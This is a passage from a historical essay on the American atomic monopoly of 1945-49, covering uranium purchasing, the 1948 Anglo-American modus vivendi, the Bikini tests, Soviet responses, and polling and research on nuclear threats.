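The United States and Britain kept cooperating on uranium throughout these disputes. In June 1944 they had set up the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves, to buy ore for both governments. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account, according to the Nuclear Museum.

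The best ore came from the Congo, a Belgian colony whose people had no say in the terms on which Belgium supplied it. In September 1944, weeks after the liberation of Brussels, Belgium agreed to supply ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide (Spaak, 1944, *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador*). It also gave the American and British governments first refusal on Congolese uranium and thorium until ten years after it completed the contract. Belgium could not use the ore for energy without their agreement, although they promised it a fair part in any commercial use they made of it.

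Groves (1945) reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* that by December 1945 the countries in the Trust's group controlled 97 per cent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. He told the Combined Policy Committee that month that the Trust was trying to get "exclusive control" of all deposits, wherever they were. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, the Trust wanted complete control of any deposits in Portugal large enough to supply another country's extensive experiments. The minutes also record that mining of thorium-bearing sands in the Indian state of Travancore had stopped while the British negotiated over them.

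Patterson, now Secretary of War, saw no alternative to this policy until the powers reached some wider arrangement. Byrnes, Bush and the British ambassador agreed. Less than three weeks earlier, their governments had publicly proposed international control. The two policies were compatible in principle, because an international authority could later have taken over the mines, but in the meantime the Trust was trying to prevent any other country from starting a nuclear program.

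Groves believed that the Soviet Union had no high-grade ore and probably could not develop its large low-grade deposits unless it completely disregarded the cost. Stalin's government did disregard the cost, mining poor ore in Central Asia and taking more from Czechoslovakia and its occupation zone in Germany, often with forced labour. In 1945 Soviet search teams also found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, roughly what Groves considered the minimum working stock for an atomic project. Controlling 97 per cent of current output therefore gave much less protection than it seemed to.

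The purchases may still have slowed the Soviet programme by leaving it with worse ore. But the belief that Soviet ore was poor reinforced Groves's forecast of a twenty-year monopoly.

### The bargain of January 1948

During the war the Combined Policy Committee sent all the Trust's uranium to the United States, leaving Britain without a reserve, according to the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*. From July 1946 the two countries divided new ore equally. Britain had no working plants to use its half, and by late 1947 it had about 3,200 tons in storage while the American programme was running short.

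Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper objected to the Quebec consent clause. On 16 November 1947 they met Robert Lovett, the Under Secretary of State, to discuss Britain and the Marshall Plan, the proposed American aid programme for Europe. According to *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*, Lovett planned to scrap the clause and get most of the British uranium moved to North America. Vandenberg was satisfied, but said he would have to propose conditions on long-term Marshall aid to Britain if Lovett failed.

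The State Department opposed officially linking uranium to European aid. On 24 November Lovett told his colleagues that the United States should not demand uranium in return for aid, and Lilienthal accepted this as the view of the meeting (State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947)). Lovett thought no British government could sell so important an asset for a sum that would barely help its finances. In 1948 he added that the United States would seem to be offering relief from want in exchange for keeping its monopoly, which would help Communist propaganda (State Department's *Acting Secretary of State to the Administrator of the Economic Cooperation Administration*). This was a reasonable fear, since TIME's *Atomic Age* (1947) had already reported complaints from French and Belgian Communist scientists about American uranium buying.

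Lovett's letter implies that the department had explained all this to the senators at the November meeting, but Forrestal's note records no such objection. According to the note, Lovett called Vandenberg's related idea of tying payments for strategic materials to Britain's loan repayments "a most interesting suggestion". Lovett may have become firmer after the meeting, or remembered himself as firmer than he was.

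The British also knew about the pressure from Congress. When talks opened on 10 December, Lovett told their ambassador that Washington had brought the talks forward to keep atomic questions out of the debate on European aid (State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947)). He did not threaten to withhold anything, but Britain was short of dollars and badly needed the aid, and its negotiators could work out that the aid might be at risk if the talks failed.

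The British delegation arrived with instructions not to give up any uranium. They went home halfway through the talks and came back ready to agree. *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948) attributed this change to the argument that the whole West depended on American bomb production. That was probably part of the reason, but Lovett was speaking to a committee that had wanted the deal, and he had no need to remind it of its own threat. On 7 January 1948 the three governments recorded the result in their own committee's minutes as a *modus vivendi*, an informal working arrangement that did not need the Senate's approval.

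| Subject | End of the war | 1946 and 1947 | From January 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic attack on a third country | Needs the other's consent | Still needs consent, on paper | Washington can decide alone |
| Information | Full exchange on shared research, plants case by case | Very little | Nine agreed subjects, within American law |
| New uranium | All to the United States | Divided equally | All Congo output to the United States for two years |
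| British atomic industry | On terms set by the president | The same, on paper | Free of that condition |

Britain gained some information and freedom to develop its own industry. Lovett told the congressional committee that the terms for exchanging information were "heavily loaded in our favor". Arneson later admitted that the United States shared less in practice than Britain wanted.

The loss of the consent clause matters most for the argument about restraint because the clause was the United States' only formal promise to let another government stop it from using the bomb. Officials had some reason to dislike it, since two leaders had agreed to it in secret and a president might have had to wait for London's approval during a Soviet attack, but they still removed an existing limit on American power. If the clause had remained, Truman would have needed Attlee's consent to use the bomb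 during the Berlin crisis six months later. Britain regained some practical influence when American bombers arrived in July 1948, because the United States then needed British airfields.

### Bikini

The United States tested two atomic bombs on surplus and captured warships at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, on 1 and 25 July 1946. American forces had taken the islands from Japan in 1944, and the Navy governed them.

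In February 1946 the military governor, Commodore Ben Wyatt, asked the 167 people of Bikini to leave temporarily for tests that he said would benefit mankind. They agreed, but the Navy had already chosen their atoll, and they had little reason to think they could refuse the governor. In March the Navy moved them to Rongerik, an uninhabited atoll with too little food and water. By early 1948 they were close to starving. The Navy took them to a camp on Kwajalein and then, in November, to Kili, a small island without a lagoon to fish in. They could not return to Bikini, where the United States continued testing until 1958.

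In July 1947 the islands became a United Nations trust territory administered by the United States, which promised to protect the inhabitants against the loss of their land. That December the United States moved about 140 people off another atoll, Enewetak, so it could conduct the 1948 tests there.

The first Bikini test took place twelve days after Gromyko proposed banning the bomb. A writer in *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, argued that the test had undermined belief in American talk of atomic disarmament. Oppenheimer had made a similar point to Truman in May, when he questioned holding a purely military test while plans for control were at such an early stage.

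The timing of the tests was careless but probably not a planned threat. Truman had approved them in January, before Acheson's committee wrote its report, mainly because the Navy wanted to know whether its ships could survive an atomic attack. He postponed them from May to July so members of Congress could attend. The United States also invited observers from every country on the UNAEC, including the Soviet Union. The first bomb missed its aiming point and sank only five ships, and some observers concluded the weapon was less terrible than they had feared.

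### Ordinary security or prolonged dominance?

Some of this conduct was ordinary security policy. Any government short of uranium would have wanted the idle British stock, and any navy would have wanted to know what an atomic bomb did to ships. But the United States wanted to keep the Portuguese deposits out of other hands whether or not its own programme needed them. Trying to control every deposit in the world makes sense only as an effort to stop others from building bombs.

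American officials would have seen little difference between the two aims. In April 1945, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that a continued American lead would make the country much safer and greatly improve the chances of world peace. Someone who believes this can regard trying to prolong a monopoly indefinitely as self-defence.

This evidence weakens the claim that the United States did not coerce others, and weakens even further the claim that it accepted limits, though none of it shows that the United States was willing to attack anyone. Other evidence suggests some restraint. The Trust paid for its ore, Lovett resisted a formal condition on Marshall aid, and the United States did not demand that Britain stop building a bomb, although the Joint Chiefs considered the British programme a disadvantage.

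How well allies and islanders fared depended largely on what they could offer the United States. Britain, which had uranium, scientists and airfields, got a poor deal but kept its atomic programme. Belgium had the Congo's ore and got a promise of a share in atomic power. The people of Bikini lost their atoll, which was all they had that Washington needed.

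## How the monopoly looked from Moscow

Britain had helped build the bomb but could not hold the United States to its promises, so Stalin had little reason to rely on American goodwill. Historians need Soviet records to learn whether he noticed American restraint, and almost none were open before the late 1980s.

Within months of Hiroshima, Arnold Wolfers tried to judge the Soviet reaction from the outside in *The Atomic Bomb and Soviet-American Relations*, a chapter he was drafting for *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Dunn and colleagues, 1946), a book on atomic strategy by scholars at Yale. He expected the Soviet Union to seek its own bomb whatever Washington intended, because no powerful country had ever willingly accepted such inferiority. He doubted that the bomb had helped American diplomats, and he suspected that Soviet leaders felt fairly sure the United States would not attack. Historians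 can now partly check these guesses.

### What survives of the Soviet record

Stalin and his ministers settled most matters by talking, and rarely wrote down what they said. The best evidence of his thinking is the cables he exchanged with Molotov and other colleagues between September 1945 and December 1946, when they were often apart because Molotov was abroad or Stalin was on one of his long holidays on the Black Sea. Pechatnov (1999) draws on these cables in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will*. The evidence for the Berlin blockade is much thinner. Researchers still could not see a considerable part of Stalin's personal archive when *The Evolution of Stalin's Postwar Perception of External Threat* was written.

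Memoirs conflict on how Stalin responded when Truman told him, at Potsdam in July 1945, that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use it on Japan, the British Foreign Secretary remembered Stalin saying thank you, and Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod.

### The pace of the bomb programme

Soviet work on a bomb began during the war with Germany and stayed small until the Americans used theirs. In October 1941 a British spy passed Moscow a report by British physicists who had concluded that a bomb was feasible. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. The historian David Holloway, who interviewed several Soviet scientists, estimates that at most about 1,000 people were working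 on the project in early 1945. That May, Beria and Kurchatov asked for 400 more, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018).

The Soviet Union expanded its atomic bomb programme after Hiroshima. Two weeks after the bombing, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) set up a Special Committee of nine, chaired by Beria. The committee could draw on uranium from Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. No other office could interfere with its industrial directorate or ask about its work without special permission. The same order put Beria in charge of all spying on foreign atomic bombs. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, about a third of them mining uranium in eastern Europe.

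There is strong evidence that the American bomb hastened the Soviet one, but American conduct during the monopoly probably made little difference to the pace. Stalin ordered that the programme have first claim on the resources of a ruined country before Byrnes hinted at the bomb in London, and ten months before Baruch presented his plan. A more threatening American policy could hardly have sped the programme up, and a gentler one would have slowed it only if Stalin had stopped wanting a bomb.

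Technical obstacles did more to determine the date of the first Soviet test. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, but trouble with plutonium production closed the first production reactor for a year, and the uranium enrichment plants produced nothing usable in a bomb until 1951. Spying made up some of the lost time. Klaus Fuchs reported that plutonium atoms sometimes split on their own, which can set off a simple bomb too early. Soviet physicists could not have measured this themselves because they had no plutonium. Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, then copied the American design because Moscow was pressing them to work quickly. The test in August 1949 came two years later than Kurchatov had first promised, but still early enough to shock Washington.

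Wolfers was therefore right that the Soviet Union would seek its own bomb regardless of American intentions. Holloway also believes Stalin would have wanted one under any American policy, and Gromyko later said much the same.

### Showing no weakness

Holloway writes that, alongside building the bomb, the Soviet Union made it a priority to deny the United States any diplomatic gain from having it first. Stalin tried to do this by showing no fear. At the London conference of September 1945 he told Molotov to concede nothing on Romania and not to worry if the talks collapsed. On 27 September he demanded "complete adamancy". In December he wrote to his closest colleagues that they would achieve nothing serious with such partners "if we begin to give in to intimidation or betray uncertainty".

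Stalin enforced this on his own ministers. That autumn he decided that Molotov had been too accommodating over Japan and too lenient with foreign journalists. He had three colleagues read Molotov a message saying that he was no longer fit to be first deputy. Molotov wept, apologised and kept his post. Soviet officials would have known that responding to American moderation in kind was risky.

Stalin's remarks about the bomb varied with his audience. *Gomulka's Memorandum of a Conversation with Stalin* (Gomulka 1945) records his private comment to Władysław Gomułka, the Polish communist leader. His other remarks come from Pechatnov, Holloway's interview and the Wilson Center.

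| When | To whom | What Stalin said |
|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | Gomułka, in private | Armies, not atomic bombs, decide wars |
| December 1945 | American and British guests at the Kremlin, after Molotov joked about the bomb | It was too serious a matter for jokes |
| January 1946 | Kurchatov, in private | Build one without sparing expense |
| 1946 | The journalist Alexander Werth, for publication | Atomic bombs are there to frighten people with weak nerves |
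| October 1946 | An American journalist, for publication | Strict international control was necessary |

Stalin's remark about weak nerves was a pose, since he was spending enormous sums on the weapon he belittled. He may have been sincere in what he told Gomułka, because the American arsenal was far too small to stop the Red Army. He could believe that armies would decide a war fought that year and still want a bomb for a later one.

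It is harder to show that the monopoly changed what the Soviet Union asked for or gave up. Pechatnov thinks Stalin was especially pushy at the London conference because he saw toughness as the best way to devalue the American bomb. But the instructions Pechatnov quotes are about Romania, Bulgaria, Japan and procedure, and do not mention the bomb. Stalin had strong reasons to hold on to Romania anyway. His demands also did not shrink after Hiroshima. He asked for a trusteeship over Tripolitania, in Libya, which would have given the Soviet Union a foothold in the Mediterranean.

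The Soviet government made small concessions on the Balkans and atomic control that December, but Stalin still believed that standing firm in the preceding months had worked. The Americans had already dropped their insistence on including France and China in the talks, and the Balkan concessions opened the way for the West to recognize governments he controlled.

Wolfers explained that the bomb was of little use in these disputes because the United States would not bomb the Soviet Union over democracy in eastern Europe, and Soviet leaders knew it. American statesmen gave up very little by promising not to use the bomb as diplomatic pressure, since the threat would not have been believable. Even the suspicion that they were counting on it could hurt Soviet pride and make agreement harder. He admitted that nobody could tell whether the bomb had made Moscow more cautious in places such as China,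 where American interests were greater.

On this evidence, historians cannot trace any concession won by the United States to the monopoly. The monopoly may have made Soviet negotiators more stubborn, but that claim relies on Pechatnov's reading of Stalin's character, since Stalin did not give the monopoly as a reason in the orders he sent to London.

### How much war Stalin would risk

In November 1945 Stalin told Gomułka that there would be no war and that talk of one was "rubbish". He said the British and Americans could not fight the Soviet Union because agitation for peace had disarmed their armies. He claimed that Western agents were spreading rumours of war to frighten Moscow into yielding over Japan, the Balkans and reparations. He left open whether the West would want a war in thirty years or so.

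No official record of this conversation exists. Stalin's summary for his colleagues, *Meeting of J.V. Stalin with V. Gomulka and G. Mintz* (1945), says that the Poles had thought a record unnecessary. Werblan found the surviving note among Gomułka's papers and recognised Gomułka's style, and he concludes in *The Conversation between Władysław Gomułka and Josef Stalin on 14 November 1945* that Gomułka probably wrote it. Stalin was also trying to embolden a nervous ally and may have sounded more confident than he felt. But he said at the same meeting that no international danger required large Soviet forces in Poland, and Holloway finds that he repeatedly told others there would be no war soon. He expected the next war in twenty or thirty years, after Germany and Japan had recovered, and invested in rockets, radar and jet aircraft to prepare for it.

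Stalin saw that the Americans were not about to attack, but he attributed this to tired soldiers and a public that wanted peace. In effect, he accepted the "could not" explanation of American restraint. A rival who believes this has no reason to be grateful and has good reason to worry about what the other side will do once it recovers its strength.

The monopoly may still have made Stalin more careful about how he challenged the West. He raised tension over Berlin but avoided fighting. CIA analysts wrote in early 1950 that the Soviet Union would probably have used its army to help communists take power in neighbouring states if it had not expected the United States to intervene. But neither example separates the effect of the atomic bomb from that of American power in general. Soviet losses in the war with Germany were also reason enough to avoid another war.

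The end of the monopoly offers a partial test of whether American bombs had been holding Stalin back. If they had, he should have become bolder once he had his own. The same analysts saw no apparent change in Soviet policy. This is only weak evidence against a strong deterrent effect, because they were writing just months after the first Soviet test, when Stalin had very few bombs, and they admitted having no information on how Moscow judged atomic war. They also wrote before North Korea, a Soviet ally, invaded the South in June 1950.

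### The Red Army as an answer to the bomb

The Soviet Union could not strike American cities in these years, but its army could occupy the countries the United States wanted to protect. The threat of invading western Europe gave Stalin a substitute for atomic retaliation.

At least one western minister felt this pressure. In April 1946 the French Foreign Minister, Georges Bidault, warned his British and American colleagues that he could not take a strong line with Moscow. According to the American record, which Pechatnov quotes, Bidault twice mentioned the possibility of finding Cossacks on the Place de la Concorde, in central Paris. The Red Army was not his only reason for caution, since he also faced an election and had communists in his government.

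There is less evidence that Stalin kept troops in Germany to offset the bomb. Novikov (1946), in *Telegram from Nikolai Novikov, Soviet Ambassador to the US*, called them a guarantee that Germany and its former allies would not be used to attack the Soviet Union again. That explanation is believable by itself after three years of German invasion. OSTI's *International Control* explains that the troops, whatever their purpose, made the bomb look indispensable to Washington. The bomb also gave Moscow another reason to keep a large army.

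### Could good intentions have reassured Stalin?

The Americans made little effort to explain themselves. Holloway finds that between Hiroshima and June 1946 the two governments never discussed what the bomb meant for their relations, only how to set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission.

In September 1945 Byrnes tried to reassure Stalin about Germany by proposing a treaty to keep the country disarmed for 20 to 25 years, which addressed the greatest Soviet fear. Molotov thought the Soviet Union should support the idea if the Americans made concessions in the Balkans. Stalin decided that Byrnes wanted to distract him from Japan, gain an equal say in Europe, and undermine existing and future Soviet alliances there. He told Molotov to agree only if the United States also signed a treaty against Japan, and Pechatnov thinks he set that condition to block the proposal.

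Novikov's telegram of September 1946 shows how Soviet officials could interpret American disarmament as a threat. Novikov compared American forces with those of the 1930s, rather than those of 1945, and reported that the army had grown considerably. He counted 486 planned bases and radio stations in the Atlantic and Pacific and concluded that Washington wanted "world domination", a phrase Molotov underlined. He barely mentioned the atomic bomb, except to say that Americans who threatened to use it were mainly trying to extract concessions. Not Even Past's *After WWII a Soviet View of U.S. Intentions* points out that he may have been writing what his superiors wanted to read, which would make the telegram better evidence of their views than of his.

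These leaders did not trust even their own scientists, and a man as suspicious as Beria was unlikely to accept a foreign government's word about its intentions. When a physicist showed him some of the first Soviet plutonium, Beria asked how he could know it was plutonium. The physicist told him to feel its warmth, and Beria answered that someone might have heated it. After the 1949 test, he asked a Soviet scientist who had watched the American explosions at Bikini whether this one had looked the same.

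More openness might have helped a little. Holloway began his research sympathetic to Niels Bohr, who hoped that telling Stalin about the bomb early would lead to cooperation. By the end, Holloway doubted that Stalin would have thought in terms of cooperation, but he still believes that a frank talk at Potsdam would have done less harm than Truman's vague remark. He concedes that Stalin might have taken frankness as a threat.

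Wolfers considered a much larger gesture, in which the United States would scrap all its bombs and the plants that made them in return for a guaranteed Soviet promise never to build any. He did not think this would stop the Soviet Union from learning how to make bombs. Americans would still know how, and each side would fear that the other might secretly build them.

Good intentions could therefore do little to reassure a rival in Stalin's position. He could see that the United States was not attacking in 1946, but he could not know what it would do in 1966 under another president and with a much larger arsenal. To be sure he could answer American bombs, he had to build his own. Stalin was unusually suspicious, and a different Soviet leader might have trusted American promises more, but the same uncertainty would have troubled any government without a bomb.

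The United States never tested whether a visible limit on its own arsenal would have worked better than promises. In November 1945, Bush and Groves suggested a pledge to leave new bomb material unassembled and open to inspection. Stalin could have checked whether the United States was keeping that pledge, though he would probably have continued his own programme meanwhile.

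## Polls, survey experiments and counts of cases

Any pledge to limit the American arsenal would have needed support at home as well as the trust of the Soviet government. Pollsters began asking Americans about the bomb in August 1945, and their polls are fairly good evidence of what voters would have tolerated. Later researchers ran survey experiments to test whether people rule out using nuclear weapons on principle, and counted how often nuclear states' threats succeed.

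### Keeping the secret and sharing control

The most detailed survey of the period took place in June and August 1946, before and after the Bikini tests. Eberhart (1947) reported the main findings, and Leonard Cottrell and Eberhart gave a full account in *American Opinion on World Affairs in the Atomic Age* (1948). Hazel Erskine compiled many of the period's other poll questions for *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1963. Graham's *The Politics of Failure* (1989) compared more than 500 surveys with government decisions.

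Gallup asked four times between August 1945 and October 1946 who should control the secret of making atomic bombs. Depending on the wording, 64 to 75 per cent wanted the United States to keep it, alone or with Britain. Support for giving it to the UN Security Council never rose above 25 per cent.

Few Americans expected the secret of the bomb to last. In February 1946, 85 per cent said other countries would find out how to make one. In Eberhart's survey, only 2 per cent thought other countries would never make one, and 5 per cent thought it would take them ten years or "a long time". The public's forecast was more accurate than Groves's. Yet many people who said other countries would soon have the bomb also opposed giving up the secret, without seeing any connection between the two views.

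Some of this opposition came from misunderstanding. A third of respondents could not say what the United Nations was for, and most of those who opposed UN control of the bomb thought it meant giving the secret to foreign countries. More people accepted the terms when pollsters spelled them out. The National Opinion Research Center (NORC) asked whether people would favour international control if, once the system was in place, it meant each of the following.

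| Condition | February 1947, in favour | October 1947, in favour | October 1949, in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN inspectors check every country, including the United States | 67% | 79% | 77% |
| The United States stops making bombs | 53% | 59% | 68% |
| An international agency controls all American atomic factories | 51% | 55% | 54% |
| The agency gets all the information it needs | 40% | 41% | 45% |
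| The United States destroys all its bombs | 39% | 40% | 57% |

Respondents were more willing to destroy the bombs in the last poll, but NORC took it just after Truman announced the Soviet test and changed the wording to stress that all other countries would have to do the same. The announcement or the new wording may partly explain the increase.

Baruch's plan included most of these terms, and a narrow majority supported even the handover of American factories. Gromyko's demand that the United States destroy its bombs before agreeing on controls was far less popular. In November 1946, 68 per cent of Americans opposed stopping production and destroying the existing bombs as a sign of good intentions. But in a NORC poll that month, slightly more people supported than opposed stopping production for one year during the negotiations. Bush and Groves had suggested a milder pledge a year earlier,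 so public opinion would probably not have prevented Truman from making it.

Graham infers that opinion hardened during 1946 by comparing answers to two different poll questions, which cannot show that anyone changed their mind. Graham describes the earlier result as 52 per cent against a unilateral handover of American bombs, but that question was about placing all American forces under a world parliament "provided that other countries did the same". The later result was 68 per cent against unilateral disarmament.

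Graham also argues that public opinion pushed a reluctant government into negotiating. In December 1945 Byrnes had NORC conduct a confidential national poll within 24 hours, and Graham thinks the results strengthened Byrnes's growing support for international control. But the poll came too late to explain the US offer to negotiate, which Truman had publicly committed himself to in November. The case for public influence is stronger with Baruch, who followed the polls closely and knew that disarmament was popular. He repeatedly asked Truman for authority to discuss it, so that Soviet delegates could not exploit his silence, but Truman refused.

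### Would voters have stopped a threat?

In 1945, Gallup found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of using the atomic bomb on Japan. In a Roper poll that autumn, 54 per cent said the United States was right to use the two bombs as it did, and 23 per cent wished it had quickly used many more before Japan could surrender. Only 5 per cent said it should have used none.

Attitudes toward threatening the Soviet Union in peacetime were different. Respondents in Eberhart's survey overwhelmingly rejected using the army and navy "to make other countries do what we think they should", which is close to a definition of compellence. But Eberhart found that such principles did not guide people's views on particular disputes, and that they complained mainly that American diplomacy gave in too much.

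Distrust of the Soviet Union grew after the war. According to Graham's figures, in the later war years an average of 48 per cent of respondents expected it to cooperate with the United States. Between February 1947 and the first Soviet test, only 22 per cent did, although the wording of the questions varied. In October 1947 Gallup reported that 76 per cent thought the Soviet Union was trying to become the ruling power of the world, while 18 per cent thought it was only protecting itself.

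Many people were willing to act on this distrust. Graham lists a poll in which 68 per cent supported sending troops or threatening war to defend Greece, but in another only 35 per cent wanted to try to stop the Soviet Union if it made war more likely. People may have been more willing to run risks for a named country under pressure than for a general policy, or they may have expected a threat over Greece to succeed without a war.

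Evidence on preventive war is much thinner, and the most useful polls come from the Korean War. In August 1950 Gallup found 60 per cent against using the atomic bomb in Korea and 28 per cent in favour. That December, after China had entered the war, Gallup asked what the United States should do if the Chinese kept sending huge numbers of troops. According to Frog in Well's *1950 Gallup Poll on Chinese Troops in Korea* (2006), 26 per cent suggested using the bomb if necessary, though not on the Soviet Union, and 2 per cent suggested attacking the Soviet Union. The question was open-ended and about Korea, so the poll probably understates support for a wider war, but it gives no sign of a large public demand for one.

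Pollsters in the 1940s chose respondents by quota, and Gallup underestimated Truman's share of the 1948 vote by about five points. Errors of that size would not affect the result on keeping the secret, where the margin was always at least 40 points, but they make the closer results uncertain.

Public opinion would probably not have barred an atomic threat that Truman presented as the defence of a country under attack. He would have found it harder to win support for an unprovoked war, though perhaps not impossible. Silverstone (2003) tested the common claim that democratic publics will not allow preventive wars in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, written as the United States prepared to invade Iraq. Most Americans disliked preventive war in the abstract, but a majority supported invading Iraq, and 77 per cent of the Senate and 69 per cent of the House of Representatives voted to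 authorise it. Supporters linked Iraq to future terrorist attacks. Americans had no closely equivalent fear in 1947, but a president who wanted a war then could also have tried to link it to a danger that voters already feared.

### Experiments with modern respondents

In a survey experiment, researchers give different versions of a story to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino used this method in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) to test whether Americans observe a nuclear taboo, a rule against using nuclear weapons even when they would be useful. Respondents read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria, and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on the laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to succeed. About half preferred it when it was twice as likely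 to succeed, so many people objected to nuclear weapons only when a conventional strike would work equally well.

Sagan and Valentino based a later survey scenario, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), on the choice Truman faced in 1945. Iran attacks an American warship and the United States invades. The president can continue the invasion, which is expected to kill 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop an atomic bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent when it would kill 2 million.

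Later studies found similar attitudes but also showed that they shift easily. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found that people in Britain, France and Israel also became more willing to choose nuclear weapons as the weapons' military advantage grew. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated a version of the Iran story with conventional bombing in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), and support fell when they prompted respondents to consider law and ethics. In *Still Taboo?* (2021), Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid descriptions of what a nuclear strike does to people also reduced support.

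These experiments are weak evidence about Truman's choices. In the stories, a nuclear strike will probably work, but the Harmon committee did not expect one to defeat the Soviet Union. Respondents also risk nothing by their answers and do not have to deal with allies or generals. They have lived through decades in which nobody used a nuclear weapon in war, while in 1948 the only precedent was the bombing of Japan. Even a perfect measure of public opinion would not show what one president thought, especially one who had already seen reports of what the bombs did.

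The experiments are more useful as evidence against relying on voters to restrain a government. If many Americans would accept a US atomic attack after seventy years without one, Americans in the 1940s were probably no more reluctant, and the polls of 1945 suggest the same.

### Do nuclear threats succeed?

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a compellent threat works best if the state making it could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat without much loss to itself. Nuclear weapons are of little use for taking territory, and a state that used them over a minor dispute would suffer serious political damage. Their argument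 fits Byrnes's failure in London.

Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion about nuclear advantage in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He divided 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons into 26 pairs of opponents and counted each pair once from each side, giving 52 observations.

| Side | Won its main aims | Did not | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
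| Larger arsenal | 14 | 12 | 54% |
| Smaller arsenal | 4 | 22 | 15% |

The gap is large, but it depends on few cases. Reclassifying two of the stronger side's 14 victories as wins for the weaker side would change the rates to 46 and 23 per cent, shrinking the gap from 38 points to 23. Which side won is often debatable. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 looks like an American victory because the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, but President Kennedy also secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The 26 pairs are also not fully independent, since several can come from the same crisis.

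The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted threats, while Kroenig counted crises, including ones in which nobody made an explicit nuclear threat. A larger arsenal might make a government bolder in a crisis without making its demands more persuasive. Kroenig's method also excludes the American monopoly.

Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, argue against the case for nuclear superiority, including Kroenig's later book, *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). They say its supporters confuse deterrence with compellence and leave out concessions by the stronger side. They also object to treating crises as interchangeable data points, because outcomes depended on particular leaders, mistakes and accidents. They re-examine the Cuban crisis, the Soviet-Chinese border conflict of 1969, the Middle East war of 1973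 and the Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan, and conclude that leaders found superiority irrelevant or dangerous.

Their objection to pooling crises is reasonable, but it would also weaken Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding, which comes from pooling threats. The objection is especially strong for the monopoly, which had no close parallel. Their own conclusion about superiority applies less well to the 1940s, because in all four of their crises the weaker side had nuclear weapons too, so leaders on the stronger side had to fear nuclear retaliation. Truman had to fear the Red Army, but not nuclear retaliation.

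### Threats that nobody had to make

Every count of threats faces a selection problem. Governments are most likely to threaten when a rival has refused to give way quietly, and a rival that fears the bomb may give way before anyone threatens it. The invented figures below show how this could hide the influence of nuclear weapons.

| | State with the bomb | State without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 100 | 100 |
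| Rival gives way before any threat | 60 | 10 |
| Threats made | 40 | 90 |
| Threats that succeed | 8 (20%) | 29 (32%) |
| Disputes won in all | 68 | 39 |

A researcher who counted only threats could conclude that the bomb was a handicap even if the state that had it won far more disputes. The opposite error is also possible, because if nuclear states threaten only when they are confident of winning, their success rate will exaggerate what the weapons contributed. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for selection statistically and still found no nuclear advantage, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the disputes in which nobody made a threat.

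Several disputes of this kind occurred during the monopoly years. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* describes how Stalin asked Truman for an occupation zone in Japan in August 1945. Truman refused, and on 27 August the Soviet military banned its ships and aircraft from heading towards Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island, to avoid a clash. A year later the Soviet government demanded changes to the treaty governing the Turkish Straits and moved modest forces into the region. Turkey refused with American and British support, and the Soviet government dropped its demands.

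Neither episode would appear on a list of explicit atomic threats, but the bomb may have influenced both. Avey sees the same caution in both as in the Berlin blockade, but Stalin may simply have wanted to avoid any war with the United States, atomic or conventional.

Avey's book, *Tempting Fate* (2019), compares the Soviet Union with Egypt, China and Iraq, which all fought nuclear-armed opponents. He argues that a non-nuclear state with a powerful army has more reason to be careful than a weaker one, because its opponent may see nuclear weapons as the only way to stop it. In 1948 the Soviet Union had about twice as many military personnel as the United States. If Avey is right, the Red Army's strength protected Stalin from an American attack but also gave the Americans their strongest reason to use the bomb if war came.

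### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States sometimes attack a rival's nuclear programme before it produces a weapon. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which governments attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities. They found that governments were more likely to do either if they had recently fought the other country, if it was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests.

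In the late 1940s the Soviet Union was highly autocratic and increasingly at odds with the United States, but the two countries had just been allies in a world war. Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings suggest that an American attack was possible but less likely than one between recent enemies. The comparison is loose because many of the attacks they studied were on a few known sites, such as the Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981, whereas American planners knew too little about the Soviet programme to target it.

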